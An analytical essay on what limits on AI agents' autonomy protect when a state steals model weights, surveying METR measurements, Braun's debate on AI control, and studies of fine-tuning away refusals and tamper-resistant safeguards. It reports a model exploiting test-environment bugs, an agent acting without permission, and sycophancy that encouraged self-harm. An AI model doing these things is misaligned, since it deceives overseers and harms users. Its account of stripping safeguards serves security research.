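# Stolen AI agents: what limits on deployment protect when model weights can be taken

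## Model weights, agents and the places where autonomy can be limited

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. Companies that develop agents usually limit what the agents may do. A person must approve certain actions, software monitors for signs of trouble, and the company can halt a session. These limits operate where the company runs the model, but the model is a file, and somebody who copies the file can run it elsewhere. How useful the limits are after a theft depends first on what the file contains and where the limits operate. So does whether a developer who cannot guard a model should train it to act on its own at all.

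### Weights

A large AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers call the strength of each connection between units a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections to improve its performance. RAND, an American research institute, used "weights" more broadly in its 2024 report on securing models to mean every parameter that a model learns in training, which is the more useful sense when discussing theft. A model's skills, such as translating Finnish or finding a fault in a program, come from the values of these parameters and are not recorded anywhere else.

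Model weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A copy is exact, and the original stays in place and keeps serving customers. The theft leaves at most an entry in an access log or a spike in network traffic, so the owner learns of it only if something recorded these and somebody checks. Whoever has the copy and computers powerful enough to run it has the model without paying to develop it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

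### How a model becomes an agent

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed it huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not particularly good at completing tasks. In *post-training*, developers prepare the model for use, partly by showing it examples of good work and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

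*Agentic training* is the part of post-training that makes a model able to work as an agent. The developer gives the model tools and a long task, such as fixing a program that fails a test, lets it make many attempts, and uses software to check which attempts succeed. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Over many such tasks, the model learns to break a job into parts, check its results, and try another route when one fails. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A developer who left out agentic training would therefore give up a large share of what has recently improved models.

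By itself, even a model with these habits only takes in text, puts out text and stops. The *harness* (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding) is the software around the model that turns its output into action. It gives the model tools and a memory, carries out the commands in the model's output, feeds back the results, and runs the model again until the job is done. A model is easy to separate from its harness. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pairs each new model it tests with a harness that suits it, sometimes the commercial coding tools Claude Code or Codex, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

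### One task, followed through

Suppose a company's billing program has begun to make about one invoice in a thousand a cent too low, and an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The program has half a million lines of code. The harness sends the model her request with a list of tools for searching the code, opening files, editing them, and running the tests. The model outputs a command to search for every place where the program rounds a number. The harness runs the search, adds the forty results to the record of the session, and sends the whole record back to the model. The model picks three results, opens those files, and finds that one function rounds before adding tax, while the others round after. It edits the function and runs the tests, and two of them fail.

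A good agent reads the failures, works out that a second part of the program relied on the old behaviour, corrects that too, and tests again, whereas a poor one would stop at the failures or rewrite the tests until they passed. The good agent's next command would install the repaired program on the live billing system. The harness requires a person to approve this, so it holds the command until the engineer clicks a button.

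Nearly all the skill in this example came from the weights, including the guess that rounding was to blame, the choice among forty results and the recovery after the failed tests. The harness provided tools and a place to keep notes, and it paused the work at the end. The developer's servers ran the computation that turned each input into an output. They also checked the engineer's account, counted her requests, filtered the text for forbidden uses and kept a log, none of which helped to find the fault. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between a *model*, such as GPT-5, and a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

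### Where the limits can sit

A developer can limit an agent's autonomy during training by leaving out some or all of the agentic training. In the harness, it can withhold tools or permissions, or confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed environment with restricted access to other machines. On its servers, it can run classifiers (programs that label each input or output as acceptable or not), monitor whole sessions, check who holds an account, and cap the number of requests per account. It can also require a person to approve an action before the harness carries it out.

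In 2026, OpenAI combined several of these for a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave the model to some of its own staff under monitoring, saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, and withdrew access. Its older controls checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. But over hours or days, a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can pause it so that the user can decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Although OpenAI was assessing its own controls on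 only a few cases, the example shows what a serious effort of this kind involves. The monitor and the pause function are part of the system in which OpenAI runs the model.

Two terms mark the distinction on which everything later turns:

1. A **deployment-only restriction** is a limit on autonomy that the developer sets where it runs the model (human approval, permissions, monitoring), while the ability itself remains in the weights.
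2. **Training-time withholding** means not training the ability to act autonomously into the model in the first place.

Developers understandably prefer deployment-only restrictions, which they can tighten in an afternoon, relax for a customer they trust, and lift when better safeguards arrive, as OpenAI did when it restored limited access to its long-running model. Withholding agentic ability by not training it deprives all customers of the agent, including honest ones, and a developer who changes its mind must then train the model further. Withholding is also a matter of degree, because a model that has absorbed a lot of code in pretraining will manage a few steps in a harness without any agentic training. A developer can withhold the ability to complete a long job reliably, but would struggle to withhold all ability to act in steps.

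Developers also commonly train models to ask before they act, a practice that fits neither definition neatly. In the billing example, the agent might stop short of the live system even if the harness had no rule about it, because training had rewarded it for stopping to ask. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model, taking steps to reduce its tendency to act without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. This restriction is in the weights, so anyone who copies the file copies the restriction too. But the developer has not withheld the ability if the model would finish the job were it never to stop and ask. How long the restriction would last if someone tried to remove it is a separate, empirical question.

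The same training may produce both restraint and ability. OpenAI found that its models grew worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. An agent that remembers on the third day what an engineer told it on the first is more obedient, and presumably also more capable.

### How much current agents can do alone

The most widely cited measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and times them, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each. Success becomes less likely as tasks grow longer, and METR's staff fit a curve to the decline. In its usual form the curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human expert time *t* as

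p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where *a* reflects how able the agent is and *b* how steeply its success falls off with length. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which p(t) is one half, that is, where log t = a/b. For OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, METR gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The agent does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was erratic on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a machine can check. METR likens the human standard to a new hire or a freelance contractor,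 who lacks an established employee's background.

By 2026 models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. METR (2026) also detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how those runs were counted. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

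On 20 November, METR published a revision with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful.

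Measurements from real work are much lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents were therefore still completing slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas METR's tests reported even odds on tasks that take a working week. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart dramatically overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

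Naam is probably right about research, where much of the work is messy and success is hard to define. But his discount may not apply to everything a thief might want an agent for. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks than planning a research programme is, because the attempt either works or it doesn't, and the agent can usually tell which. A real network is still messier than a test, so a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can do a week's worth of expert intrusion. Even by the lower figures, though, these systems finish hours of skilled work unaided, about half the time at the short end, and they did so roughly twice as often in October as in March.

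## The argument from theft, premise by premise

Suppose a developer has trained an agent that can finish days of skilled computer work, and lets customers use it only if a person approves each risky step. An intelligence service copies the weights and runs them in its own data centre, where nobody has to approve anything. People have drawn at least three conclusions from stories like this one. Some need much more support than others, and listing the story's assumptions helps show which.

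### Five premises

1. Agentic training puts the ability to act alone into the weights.
2. Deployment restrictions bind only the copies that the developer runs.
3. A capable state can steal the weights while they still matter.
4. The thief can run them to serious effect.
5. Had the developer not trained the agent, the thief would have lacked comparable autonomy for a significant time.

Premise 1 extends the lesson of the billing example to agents in general. It would be false if agents' independence came from something the thief failed to copy, such as a separate planning model that stayed on the developer's servers. The premise covers only the reliable, long-running autonomy that agentic training adds, and the thief still has to supply a harness.

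Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since the thief's copy runs without the developer's software. A possible exception is a model trained to stop and ask, because that behavior is stored in the stolen weights. But Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers could remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the stolen model a little further on examples they choose.

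Premise 3 combines a claim about what states can do with a claim about timing. States have stolen things that their owners badly wanted to keep. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, many of whose designs China obtained. But weights lose their value as better models appear, so stealing a model two years after everyone else has overtaken it would not make premise 3 true.

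Premise 4 requires the thief to have enough computers to run the model and a use for it that makes a serious difference. Maintaining a ministry's payroll software, for example, would not be such a use. A copy of the weights does not teach the thief much about building the next model. According to Banerjee, weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about how the developer made it, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the developer's secrets about making the model. But a thief who takes only the weights gets one working model, and most of the harm has to come from using it.

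Premise 5 is the hardest of the five to check because it concerns what would have happened if the developer had acted differently. It fails if the thief could have downloaded an equally able agent, or could have stolen the same developer's model before it had agentic training and added that training in a few weeks. A developer that withholds agentic training still has a powerful model under the same weak security, so the protection depends on how hard it is for a thief to add the training.

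Premises 3, 4 and 5 are all matters of degree, and a rough formula shows how they combine. Let *p* be the probability that a state steals the weights, and *h* the harm per month that it would do with the agent, over and above what it could do without one. Let *L* be the agent's lead time in months, meaning the time for which it can do something that no model otherwise available to the thief can do. Finally, let *d* be the delay in months between the end of training and the day on which the thief has the agent working. The expected harm that withholding would prevent is then about

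p × h × (L − d)

if *L* is greater than *d*, and nothing otherwise. Take invented figures of nine months for the lead time and six for the delay. The thief has three months in which the agent gives it something it could not get elsewhere. If another company publishes an equally capable model three months sooner than expected, the lead time falls to six months and withholding prevents nothing, even if the theft was certain. The formula ignores a good deal (a state can do lasting damage in a week), but it does show that a developer has other ways to reduce the harm besides declining to train. It can make theft less likely, or make it slower.

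### Three conclusions

The conclusions that people draw are these:

A. If someone steals the weights, deployment-only restrictions do not bind the thief.

B. Withholding agentic training would have protected against the harm that the thief does.

C. Training an agent amounts to releasing it.

Conclusion A needs only premises 1 and 2. It is conditional, so it holds even for a developer whose weights are never stolen, and it is hard to reject for limits in the harness or on the servers. So a developer estimating the damage a thief could do with its agent should not lower its estimate because of the approval button.

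Conclusion B needs all five premises, so a developer can accept A and reject B. Suppose a state steals an agent in March, but another company released an open-weight model in February that does the same work equally well. The approval rules do not restrain the thief, so A holds. But if the developer had withheld agentic training, the thief would have lost nothing, because it would have downloaded the other company's model, and the developer's honest customers would have gone without an agent. Premise 5 is therefore false in this case. Similar cases arise if premise 3 is false (the spies get in only after the model has become ordinary) or premise 4 is false (the thief has so few suitable chips that it can run only a handful of copies). In all these cases, neither the restrictions nor withholding the training would work against a thief.

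C can be false even if all five premises are true. Suppose a single intelligence service steals an agent a year ahead of anything else it could obtain and uses it to break into foreign networks. Withholding would have prevented this, so B is true. But the service tells nobody and guards its copy at least as carefully as the developer did. Criminal gangs and a hundred other governments therefore do not have the agent, whereas they would all have had it on the day the developer published the weights. To reach C, the argument must also show at least that theft is close to certain, and that what the thief does with the agent, or passes on to others, is about as bad as general availability. Both might be true of some agent and some thief. If the service that stole the agent was also the user everyone feared most, for example, it matters little that the gangs did not get it. But both claims need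 evidence of their own.

A and C are easy to confuse, because both can be stated as "supervision won't help once the weights are gone". Critics can confuse them too. Showing that theft is much less bad than publication answers C but not A.

### METR on models that nobody has deployed

The worry about theft predates today's agents. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argued for an extraordinary effort on security, partly to stop incautious groups from getting powerful AI by hacking more careful ones. It cites the Manhattan Project as a case where security failed despite enormous stakes. That argument is about theft by reckless developers and does not address what a careful developer should refrain from training.

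METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, comes closer to it. METR criticised safety policies that centre on testing a model before its public release. Such testing suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer. METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it, because thieves may take it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Society expects laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to have strong security long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted the same for developers of models that could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons. It concluded that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat.

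Models of this kind can stay out of public view for a long time. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them. They think a growing number will probably be used only there, possibly for their entire working lives. Premise 5 is most plausible in this situation, because a thief who stole such a model would have something no customer could buy.

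METR's post addresses training most directly in a footnote. A developer that takes a model off its public service ends the risk from malicious customers, and one that stops using the model internally ends the risks of internal use. Stopping training does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than deployment. That seems right, although a developer can still delete the weights or move them to a machine with no network connection, as long as nobody has already stolen them. This would be painful, but it would work, and nobody can do the same with weights already published. Training is harder to undo than deployment but easier to undo than release, so METR's footnote does not support conclusion C.

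METR doesn't draw conclusion C. It asks developers to forecast their next models' capabilities, avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, and prioritize securing the weights over developing more powerful models. A developer could follow this advice by improving its security or by holding back from building more powerful models. METR also doesn't single out agentic training, and its argument applies equally to a model that only answers questions about viruses.

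The post also offers some support for supervision. METR lists copying its own weights to outside machines among the things a misaligned agent might do inside the company. A monitor that catches the attempt prevents the loss of the weights. Conclusion A concerns what happens after a theft, so it leaves open whether supervision makes some thefts less likely.

### Braun's steps

Dan Braun, in *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, took aim at a particular field of research. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if the model is working against its developer. Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), had noticed that when he raised the security of models with colleagues in AI safety, they tended to agree that it mattered and to add that it did not affect their own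 work. He thought it did, for the following reasons:

1. AI control deals with models that deliberately try to subvert their developers.
2. Such models are likely to have very general abilities, and to be able to do significant harm unless someone takes countermeasures.
3. The institutions best at hacking would probably spend a great deal of money and political capital to steal these models, or to steal enough insight to reproduce them.
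4. If they succeed, work on control will not prevent the models from doing significant harm.
5. Current developers are not on track to withstand high-priority operations by such institutions in the coming years.
6. Control will therefore be useful in those years only under one or more of five conditions.

The argument could fail under any of several conditions. Scheming models might not be capable enough to attract the best thieves, or only developers who can keep such thieves out might build them. Control research might become useful later, once secure developers exist. Theft alone might do less harm than theft combined with the model's escape from its developer, though Braun thought this defence much weaker for models that could threaten humanity's existence. Or the thieves might apply adequate control themselves and not misuse the model.

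Braun's steps 3 and 5, on whether states would try and whether they would succeed, together make up premise 3. His step 4 covers premises 1, 2 and 4. He has no equivalent of premise 5 and does not need one, because he is asking whether control is useful, not whether developers should train the models. Anyone who cites Braun in favour of withholding agentic training has to supply premise 5 from elsewhere.

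His models also differ from the agent in the theft argument, which need not be scheming. A faithful agent is dangerous in the hands of a hostile intelligence service because it does whatever its operator asks. This affects Braun's last way out. A thief who has stolen a treacherous model has a selfish reason to control it, and everyone else benefits if he does, whereas better control of an obedient agent makes it more useful to the thief.

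### Replies to Braun

Two readers, Zach and Ryan, pointed out that the objection applied to more than control. Braun agreed, widened the title, and extended the claim to any approach that relies on a raw model plus substantial effort in operating it, such as using interpretability to monitor a model. Approval rules for agents are one such approach, so the wider claim applies to them.

Another commenter on *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?* thought that Braun should have taken the objection even further, because it also counts against working on alignment. Even if a developer has fully aligned its model, so that the model has the goals the developer intended and needs no special handling, someone could still steal it. The theft might lead to a war fought with AI, or to a race in which the developer feels forced to build stronger and less trustworthy models.

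It is more sensible to read this as a point about how much depends on security than as a claim that alignment research is a waste of time. Alignment changes the weights, so a thief copies its effects, at least until he trains them away, and premise 2 does not apply to it. The harm in the commenter's example comes from how governments and companies react to a theft. Assessing that harm would require knowing a good deal about wars and races, and the fact that an approval button stays behind on the developer's servers does not affect it. Ryan thought security was plausibly more important than technical safety work done in advance, and that the field probably underestimates it, but he also judged it notably harder to make progress on.

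Ryan's main disagreement with Braun was over what control is for. He argued that even if a misaligned model were on a public file-sharing network, its developer would still want to get honest work out of the copies it ran itself, on security or alignment for instance. The developer would also want to stop the model from gaining power inside the company, say by running itself unmonitored with full permissions. This seems correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a theft makes supervision pointless. The argument is also compatible with A. The engineer with the faulty billing program still needs to know that the agent won't install something disastrous on the live system, whatever a foreign service is doing with its own copy.

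Ryan expected things to be much worse if a powerful AI were stolen, particularly by several parties, but he thought "it isn't obviously fatal". In his scenario, China steals the model and uses it heavily. The developer and China then agree to slow down and to take enough precautions that the model does not escape from either of them. The developer uses the extra time to put huge amounts of AI labour into finding a more robust and less demanding way to align models. China need not be good at control in general, as long as its copy does not escape. The agreement is the weak point, because the developer's side would have to make it with the government that had just stolen the model. Ryan granted that poor security makes it difficult to make any sizable sacrifice for safety, including going slowly, without substantial coordination or very forceful action by the US government.

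After the exchange, Braun thought he had underestimated how much control anyone would need to get useful work out of a scheming model. He hoped this would lead thieves to use control too, or make the model less attractive to steal, but he did not want to rely much on that. Someone else in the thread suggested publishing the control techniques and code, because thieves don't want to lose control of a powerful system either. Publishing them is an easy precaution against treacherous models, but it doesn't protect against a thief who can control the stolen agent and uses it to attack a power grid.

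A commenter called robo challenged premise 2 by proposing that models be trained to produce nothing useful without approval from a second model. This restriction would be part of the weights and so would be stolen with them. The objection, conceded in reply, was that a thief would also take whatever unlocks the model, so the example did not work as it stood. The underlying hope was that developers might make the parts of future systems depend on one another, so that removing the safety parts would reduce performance. Nobody in the thread showed how to do this, but if somebody did, conclusion A would no longer hold for limits of that kind.

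Braun had also suggested that control research encourages developers to build dangerous models by making them seem manageable. Ryan answered that this is true of other safety strategies as well. That is correct, but the concern is especially strong for agents. If a developer would not have trained an agent without an approval system, then the approval system is part of the reason the agent exists and can be stolen. The system could therefore increase the risk from theft even if it works well for customers.

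The most hopeful reply combined two of Braun's conditions. In this plan, developers use controlled AI to improve computer security until AI systems can write software for the most critical systems and prove it correct without human help, and even states can no longer break in. Its success depends on the defenders finishing before a state steals the model they are using. The plan is also a reason not to withhold agentic training from all models, because rebuilding a company's defences is long, intricate work that a developer would want an agent to do.

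## What a thief gets and what it takes to use it

Suppose the defenders are too slow, and an intelligence service copies the agent that repaired the billing program. The service has its copy look for a fault in another half a million lines of code. This time the code belongs to a foreign telephone company, and the service wants to use the fault to break in.

### Restrictions that stay behind

The thief writes or downloads a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, and leaves out the button for approving the agent's actions. The thief also chooses which tools the agent may use and which machines it can reach, so the developer's permissions and sandbox no longer apply. The developer's session monitor receives no record of what the stolen copy does. Request caps and identity checks don't apply either, because they are tied to customer accounts and the thief runs the model without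 one.

Classifiers are separate programs, and a thief might copy them along with the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses the similar case of a developer who publishes such filters with a model's weights. The paper says this can be very valuable, presumably because honest users will leave the filters on, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

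The developer also loses the power to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, people download more than three million times a month. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally, writing that many safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a bad version, and that publishing the weights removes all of these powers. Both works are about publication, but the developer loses the same powers over a stolen copy.

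Premise 2 therefore holds for every restriction in the harness or on the servers. Engineers have proposed designs that would tie a model to its owner more closely, and Casper and colleagues review three of them as intermediate steps towards open release:

- The developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own servers and gives users the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and a thief who has broken into the servers would find both parts anyway.
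- The model runs only on particular secure chips. This could in principle stop a thief, but it requires highly specialised hardware, and nobody yet knows whether it is practical.
- The developer encrypts the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Current methods cope with tens of millions of parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in a trillion-parameter model.

### Restraints that travel with the copy

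A stolen model keeps its trained habit of pausing for approval before a risky step, but the thief can get around this without altering the weights. The request goes to the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, and the thief can program the harness to approve every request. Nothing in the reply shows whether it came from a careful engineer or from a line of code, so the habit protects people only when someone responsible answers the requests.

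Refusals are more of an obstacle. If the developer has trained the agent to decline work on break-ins, the stolen copy will decline too, and the service must train this behaviour away. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and earlier helped build Anthropic's security team, described an early experiment on this to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. Meta had worked hard to teach its Llama 2 models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Ladish and his students trained the versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters a little further, at a cost of a couple of hundred dollars or less. The resulting models still followed instructions but no longer refused. According to Ladish, safety training teaches a model to hold back some of what it has learned from the internet but does not delete it, so a few more examples are enough to undo this training.

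The research group FAR.AI got similar results with stronger models. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a scale of how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80%. The team could fine-tune the three closed models only through the companies' own services, so it had less access to them than a thief would have.

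Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone assessing the risks of a model that people can fine-tune should assume it will help with any request as well as it can. They also want developers to test models both before and after adding safeguards. This is good advice, but a developer who follows it will have an unguarded version of the model somewhere on its servers, and a thief who finds that version won't need to train it to remove safeguards.

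### Safeguards designed to last

Developers did not design ordinary refusals to survive an attack on the weights, so it is perhaps no surprise that they don't. Some researchers have tried to design safeguards that do. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which trains the model against simulated attackers. The method takes the current weights, works out what they would become if an attacker trained them further, and adjusts them so that the attack achieves less. It then repeats this with other attacks. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that minimise

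a × (average success of the attacks) + b × (loss of ordinary ability),

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, a file of random numbers would be a perfect solution, since no attack could make it dangerous and no customer could make it useful.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples. They excluded attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own models without safeguards. They reported that their method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of further training in tests with up to 26 attacks.

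In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the weights that the TAR team had released. The protected model was supposed to have lost its knowledge of biological weapons, and it scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues ran three of the TAR team's original attacks five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before protection. The TAR team's published results fell within the range of these runs, so the team had reported them correctly but had not run the attacks often enough to see how badly the defence could fail.

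Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, which is meant to scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material. Training the protected model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its answers to harmful questions. The harmless examples could not have taught it those answers, so the information must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues recommend treating claims of durability like the ratings on safes, which might certify that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. Such a rating is useful if a guard checks the safe every ten minutes, but a thief with a stolen model in his own data centre has no time limit.

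In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, usually with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the attacks could push every model above 0.74. They also applied seven published defences to three models. One of these, TAR, reduced the average harmfulness score of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge without preventing most of the harmful answers.

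The defences sometimes helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and few harmful examples. One of them, Booster, reduced one model's harmfulness after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. So these methods may protect against an amateur, or a company that damages a model's safeguards by accident, but the thief in premise 3 is neither.

Most of the models in this study had eight billion parameters or fewer, whereas the models that states would want to steal are probably far larger. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which were about as easy to tamper with. Cost does not look like much of a barrier either. Casper and colleagues note that in tests by outsiders, the best tamper-resistant models withstand only several hundred training steps, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.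 Larger models cost more to train, but if Ladish's figure of a couple of hundred dollars for 70 billion parameters grew in proportion to size, a trillion-parameter model would still cost only about $3,000 to tamper with.

Crude tampering damages a model, and these figures understate the difficulty this causes a thief who wants an agent. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Murphy and colleagues produced a version of R1 that almost never refused but had stopped reasoning. Small losses matter more over a long job than in a single answer. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps in a row to go right, and tampering reduces its reliability at each step from 99.5% to 99%. Its chance of finishing falls from about 37% to 13%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true loss would be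 smaller. The tests showed only that altered models could still answer questions, so a thief would have to check separately that his could still work for hours. A competent team could alter several copies, test them and keep the best.

### Removing a restraint and adding an ability

It seems to be much harder to teach a model what its developer left out. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The stricter of their two filters discarded 8–9% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added afterwards.

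This is the best experimental support for training-time withholding, but it does not fully apply to autonomy. O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge of a subject, which a filter can recognise by its vocabulary, but no particular vocabulary marks the habit of checking one's work and trying another approach. Casper and colleagues say that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and they leave open whether it can separate closely connected abilities such as attacking and defending computers. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can often find that information itself.

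Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tested how dangerous somebody else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it further by reinforcement learning, partly on hacking contests in which it worked as an agent. The result was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI was assessing a model it hoped to release, so another team might have got more out of it. But even specialists looking for the worst case could not bring the weaker model up to the level of the stronger one. This supports premise 1, because a thief who steals the stronger model gets an ability that further training of a weaker model may not give him. How quickly he could add agentic training to an equally strong model that lacked it is a separate question, and premise 5 depends on the answer.

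### What the thief has to supply

The thief needs software that specifies how the model's layers fit together to run the stolen weights, and the weights may come without it. A commenter on Banerjee's post noted that a bare list of numbers would be harder to use than a file that also records the model's structure. But someone who got far enough into the developer's network to copy the weights could probably have copied this software too.

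The thief also needs a harness. METR pairs models with whichever harness suits them, which shows that outsiders can supply one, but the thief's agent may do worse at first if the developer trained the model with tools that the thief lacks. An intelligence service doesn't need the developer's connections to customers' email and code, because it has to build tools for its own targets anyway.

The thief also doesn't get the developer's staff, who know which instructions confuse the model, when it loses track of a long job, and how it misbehaves when unsupervised. OpenAI learned some of this about its long-running model only by letting employees use it under monitoring. The service will have to learn it for itself, and a mistake could expose an operation that took years to prepare, for instance if the agent tries to enter a system it was told to leave alone. The service may well restore an approval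 step, but to keep the break-in from being detected.

Later improvements don't reach the stolen copy. When a developer fixes a fault in a model it hosts, every customer gets the fix at once. Tse and colleagues point out that improvements to an open-weight model, by contrast, help only those who choose to install them. A thief can't install the developer's fixes unless he steals again, and in the meantime other models overtake his. These shortages lengthen the delay before the agent is working, *d* in the rough formula for expected harm. A state whose engineers already run open-weight models has most of the skills it needs, so its added delay is probably weeks or months rather than years.

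### One server or five hundred

Computers are the largest thing the thief must provide. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one terabyte when stored at one byte per parameter, half the space assumed in the earlier example. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total, so the weights fit in one machine with 128 GB to spare.

A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips have to read the weights from memory for each new token. Eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes a second, enough to read this model's weights at most 38 times a second. Each pass can produce the next token for many sessions at once, so the number of agents that can work at the same time depends largely on the spare memory, which has to hold the record of every session. If a long session takes up 6 GB, there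 is room for about 20 agents. At $3 per chip per hour, renting the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Twenty agents running nonstop work as many hours a week as 84 full-time employees, though this comparison doesn't account for how fast the agents work or how often they fail.

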